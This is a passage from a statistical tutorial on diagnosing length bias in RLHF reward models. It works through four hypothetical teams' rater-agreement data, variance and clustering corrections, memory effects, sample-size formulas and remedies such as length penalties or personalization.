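| 2 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.565 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.505 |

Converting the first two columns to log-odds and subtracting gives the model excess. Half the gap between the two agreement rates gives the variance between raters, and its square root is the standard deviation:

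| Team | Raters' lean | Model's lean | Model excess | Standard deviation between raters | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.07 | The reward model |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.35 | Differences between raters |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | A shared preference |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.24 | A mixture |

Teams 1 and 3 can't conclude that their raters are all alike. With 400 repeats, a true standard deviation of nearly 0.2 could easily produce estimates as low as theirs.

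### What each team should do

| Team | Next check | Remedy | Remedy to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat some pairs in which one answer is clearly better | Retrain on the controlled pairs, using the raters' actual votes | Dropping raters for inconsistency |
| 2 | Find out whether raters read the instructions the same way | Let users choose a length | A length penalty for everyone |
| 3 | Read the padding, then decide whether the preference is acceptable | Penalize padding or relabel, but only if it isn't | Personalization |
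| 4 | See whether raters' leans carry over to other pairs | Subtract the excess, then offer a choice of length if they do | Subtracting the model's whole lean |

Team 1's raters repeated only 51% of their choices, either because they were careless or because they saw no difference between the answers. Testing them on pairs where one answer is clearly better would show which explanation is right.

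In Team 2, half the raters might pick the padded answer 85% of the time and the other half 15%. The repeats can't show whether these raters want different things or read the instructions differently. If the instructions are the cause, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend fixing them instead of personalizing.

Rater codes would let Team 2 estimate each person's lean, but that wouldn't be enough to serve everyone. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) simulated 60 raters, each leaning toward or against certain groups of first names, and had them vote on answers signed with different names. Their method, a version of direct preference optimization (DPO) that also estimates each rater's lean, produced estimates that correlated with the true leans at 0.95 or higher. Yet the resulting language model was almost the same as one trained with a single lean for all raters, because a chatbot can't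 adapt to a person without information about who is asking.

Team 3's raters may favor the longer answers because those answers are better, or because the raters are biased toward length. Ferrara and colleagues prove that when raters share the lean, we can't distinguish these explanations from votes alone, however many we collect. Adding 0.3 to the quality of every longer answer and subtracting 0.3 from every rater's bias toward length leaves the probability of every vote unchanged. Team 3's lean of 0.75 could therefore be all quality, all bias or any combination. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice between these explanations normative, though they suggest that a few judgments from people known to be unbiased could help.

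Their test on MultiPref also shows why Team 3 should avoid remedies for annotator disagreement. In that dataset, an answer at least 1.5 times as long as its rival won about 73% of the time. Ordinary DPO made a small language model's answers 96 tokens longer. Group-DRO, a method that gives more weight to poorly served groups, removed none of this increase, because the raters shared the preference. R-DPO, a length correction, removed 77% of it but left the model favoring shorter answers. BA-DPO removed about half. When the researchers ran R-DPO at its published strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens and used more Markdown formatting than under ordinary DPO. Lamparth and colleagues describe similar side effects.

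### Team 4 in full

Team 4 starts by dividing the reward model's lean:

- model's lean: ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85
- raters' lean: ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20
- model excess: 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65

About three quarters of the model's lean toward padded answers is bias that the raters don't share. Subtracting 0.65 from the score advantage of padded answers would lower the model's average from 70% to about 55%, in line with the raters. Subtracting the full 0.85 would overcorrect, because it would also remove the part of the lean that the raters share.

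The next step is to measure how much the raters differ:

variance between raters = (0.625 − 0.505) / 2 = 0.06

Raters differ in how often they pick the padded answer, with a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. This would happen, for example, if half picked it 79% of the time and the other half 31%.

If all the labels are independent, the standard error of same-rater agreement is √(0.625 × 0.375 / 400), or 0.024, and that of different-rater agreement is 0.025. The difference between the two agreement rates has a standard error of 0.035. The variance is half that difference, so its standard error is 0.017. The 95% interval for the variance runs from about 0.03 to 0.09, so the standard deviation is probably between 0.16 and 0.31.

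### Why the true error is larger

The 400 repeats come from only 40 people. If one of them has an unusually strong taste for padding, that taste affects all 10 of their repeats. If raters' tastes are spread smoothly, allowing for this raises the standard error of the variance from 0.017 to about 0.020. If 10 people had supplied all the labels, the standard error would be about 0.027.

The effect on the raters' win rate is much larger. When each rater gives *k* labels, the variance of the average grows by a factor of:

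1 + (k − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same rater. If each of Team 4's raters responds to padding the same way throughout, ρ is 0.06 / (0.55 × 0.45), or 0.24. With 20 labels per rater, the factor is 5.6, so the 800 first-round labels are equivalent to about 140 independent ones. The margin of error on the 55% grows from 3 points to 8.

Team 4 therefore can't tell whether its raters favor padding at all. The excess of 15 points is still clear, since it is almost twice the margin of error. (If the 40 raters were the whole pool that labeled the training data, the error from choosing raters would disappear, because there would be nobody else to represent.)

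Labels can also be correlated when items share a prompt. If a team writes four controlled pairs from each prompt, a prompt that happens to suit long answers counts four times. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a reading test for language models in which many questions share a passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

Extra repeats of the same pair may add little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten repeated ratings by a language model were worth between one and two independent ratings. People may vary more between repeats, but their repeated ratings aren't fully independent either.

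A regression can account for both kinds of clustering with one random effect for each rater and another for each pair. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends this kind of crossed model, with random slopes where a condition varies within a group. Some raters may also respond unusually to particular items. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found a similar interaction in VariErr NLI, where people judged one another's labels and certain pairs of people consistently agreed or disagreed.

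These corrections are less reliable with few raters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that clustered standard errors tend to be too small with few clusters, and that pilot studies are usually too small to estimate the correlation within clusters well.

Grouping labels by rater also misses anything that affects all the raters at once. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that shared working conditions could make raters' labels correlated. If every two labels had a correlation of even 0.001, the pool could never provide more information than 1,000 independent labels, however many labels were collected.

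### How many more labels would Team 4 need?

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number of independent judgments needed for a 90% chance of detecting a preference:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is how far the win rate is from 50%. With 400 judgments, a team can reliably detect a lean of about 8 points. Detecting Team 4's 5-point lean takes about 1,050 judgments.

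Because Team 4's labels are clustered, the team would need about 290 raters with 20 labels each, or 5,800 labels. With five labels each, it would need about 410 raters but only 2,050 labels. Getting more labels from the same 40 people wouldn't work, because the margin of error could never fall below 7.6 points. Recruiting many people and asking each for a few labels is therefore the best way to measure the average, but estimating individual tastes requires many labels per person.

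### If raters remember their first answers

The agreement formula assumes that raters judge a repeated pair afresh. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, asked people to reproduce an earlier survey answer after about 20 minutes. Sixty percent could, and they estimated that 17% did so because of memory.

Suppose Team 4's raters copied 17% of their repeats from memory. Their agreement on the remaining repeats would be:

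(0.625 − 0.17) / 0.83 = 0.548

The variance between raters then falls from 0.06 to 0.022, which is too small to detect reliably with 400 repeats. If the raters had copied 24% of their repeats from memory, that would explain the whole gap. Team 4 would no longer have good evidence that its raters differ, so it shouldn't start personalizing. The model excess would stay the same because it uses only first-round labels.

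Team 2's diagnosis is more secure. If its raters had copied 17% of their repeats, its standard deviation would fall only from 0.35 to 0.31, and they would have to have copied 48% to explain the gap. Team 1's raters can't have copied even 17%, because that would have raised their agreement to about 58%, well above the actual 51%.

A longer interval would help, but it may need to be very long. *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023) cites an earlier study in which about 70% of people correctly repeated an answer after nine minutes and about 40% after two weeks. In the paper's own survey, some people still remembered their answers after four months, though the effect was small. People also remembered extreme answers more often. If raters mostly remember choices they would have made again anyway, the correction above is too large.

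Team 4 can largely avoid the problem by comparing each rater's choices on different pairs, as the table of next checks suggests.

### If the padding carries information

A rewriter asked only to pad an answer may also add useful facts. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) separates an answer's desirability from how much information it contains, and a longer answer can differ in both.

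For Team 3, this could remove the problem. If its raters like the extra facts and are indifferent to real padding, the reward model has learned something useful, and a penalty would remove facts that people want. How often different raters agree is a rough check. Suppose 40% of the longer answers add useful facts and win 86% of the time, while the rest win 56%. The overall win rate would still be 68%, but different raters would agree about 61% of the time instead of 56.5%. With 400 pairs, that difference is too small to detect reliably, so someone should also read the pairs.

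For Team 4, the excess of 0.65 would remain, but what the model overvalues could change. Suppose the team removes the extra facts, keeps the length the same and collects new votes. Raters now pick the longer answer 45% of the time. The remedy depends on the reward model's new average:

| Model's average without the extra facts | Excess from length itself | Excess from the extra facts |
|---|---|---|
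| 62% | 0.69 | −0.04 |
| 47% | 0.08 | 0.57 |

A length correction is right in the first case but not in the second, where the model mainly overvalues the extra facts. Fein and colleagues similarly aimed in their tests to remove the effect of length when correctness stays the same, without removing it everywhere.

### A checklist

1. Choose the standard for bias, and write down the smallest lean that would change the remedy.
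2. Build the controlled pairs and read them for added facts or other side effects.
3. Collect votes with rater codes, a tie option and random answer order, and repeat some pairs later.
4. Subtract the raters' lean from the model's to find the excess.
5. Compare same-rater and different-rater agreement, then check whether raters' leans carry over to new pairs.
6. Calculate margins of error that allow for clustering by rater and by item.
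7. If raters share a lean, decide whether it is acceptable.
8. Correct each cause by the amount measured, then run a short training test and check accuracy, confidence and sycophancy as well as length.

### When to stop

Before collecting labels, the team should set a budget and allow for at most one extra round. If it keeps adding labels until a result becomes significant, it will eventually find an effect by chance.

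Suppose the smallest excess that matters is 5 points. If the whole 95% interval is above 5, the team should correct the excess. If the whole interval lies between −5 and 5, it can leave the model alone. Otherwise, it should calculate how many more labels it needs and collect them if the budget allows. If not, it should stop and, as Lee recommends, report that the test was underpowered rather than that there was no difference.

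Team 4's excess is between about 7 and 23 points, so a correction is justified. The best estimate of the excess is 0.65 in log-odds, but a cautious team could start by subtracting 0.3, about the lowest value in the interval. The team should not correct for the raters' own lean, because that could be zero.

Team 3 can stop collecting votes once it has confirmed that its raters share the preference and that the longer answers add only padding. Whoever is responsible for the chatbot must then decide whether to give people the padding they prefer.
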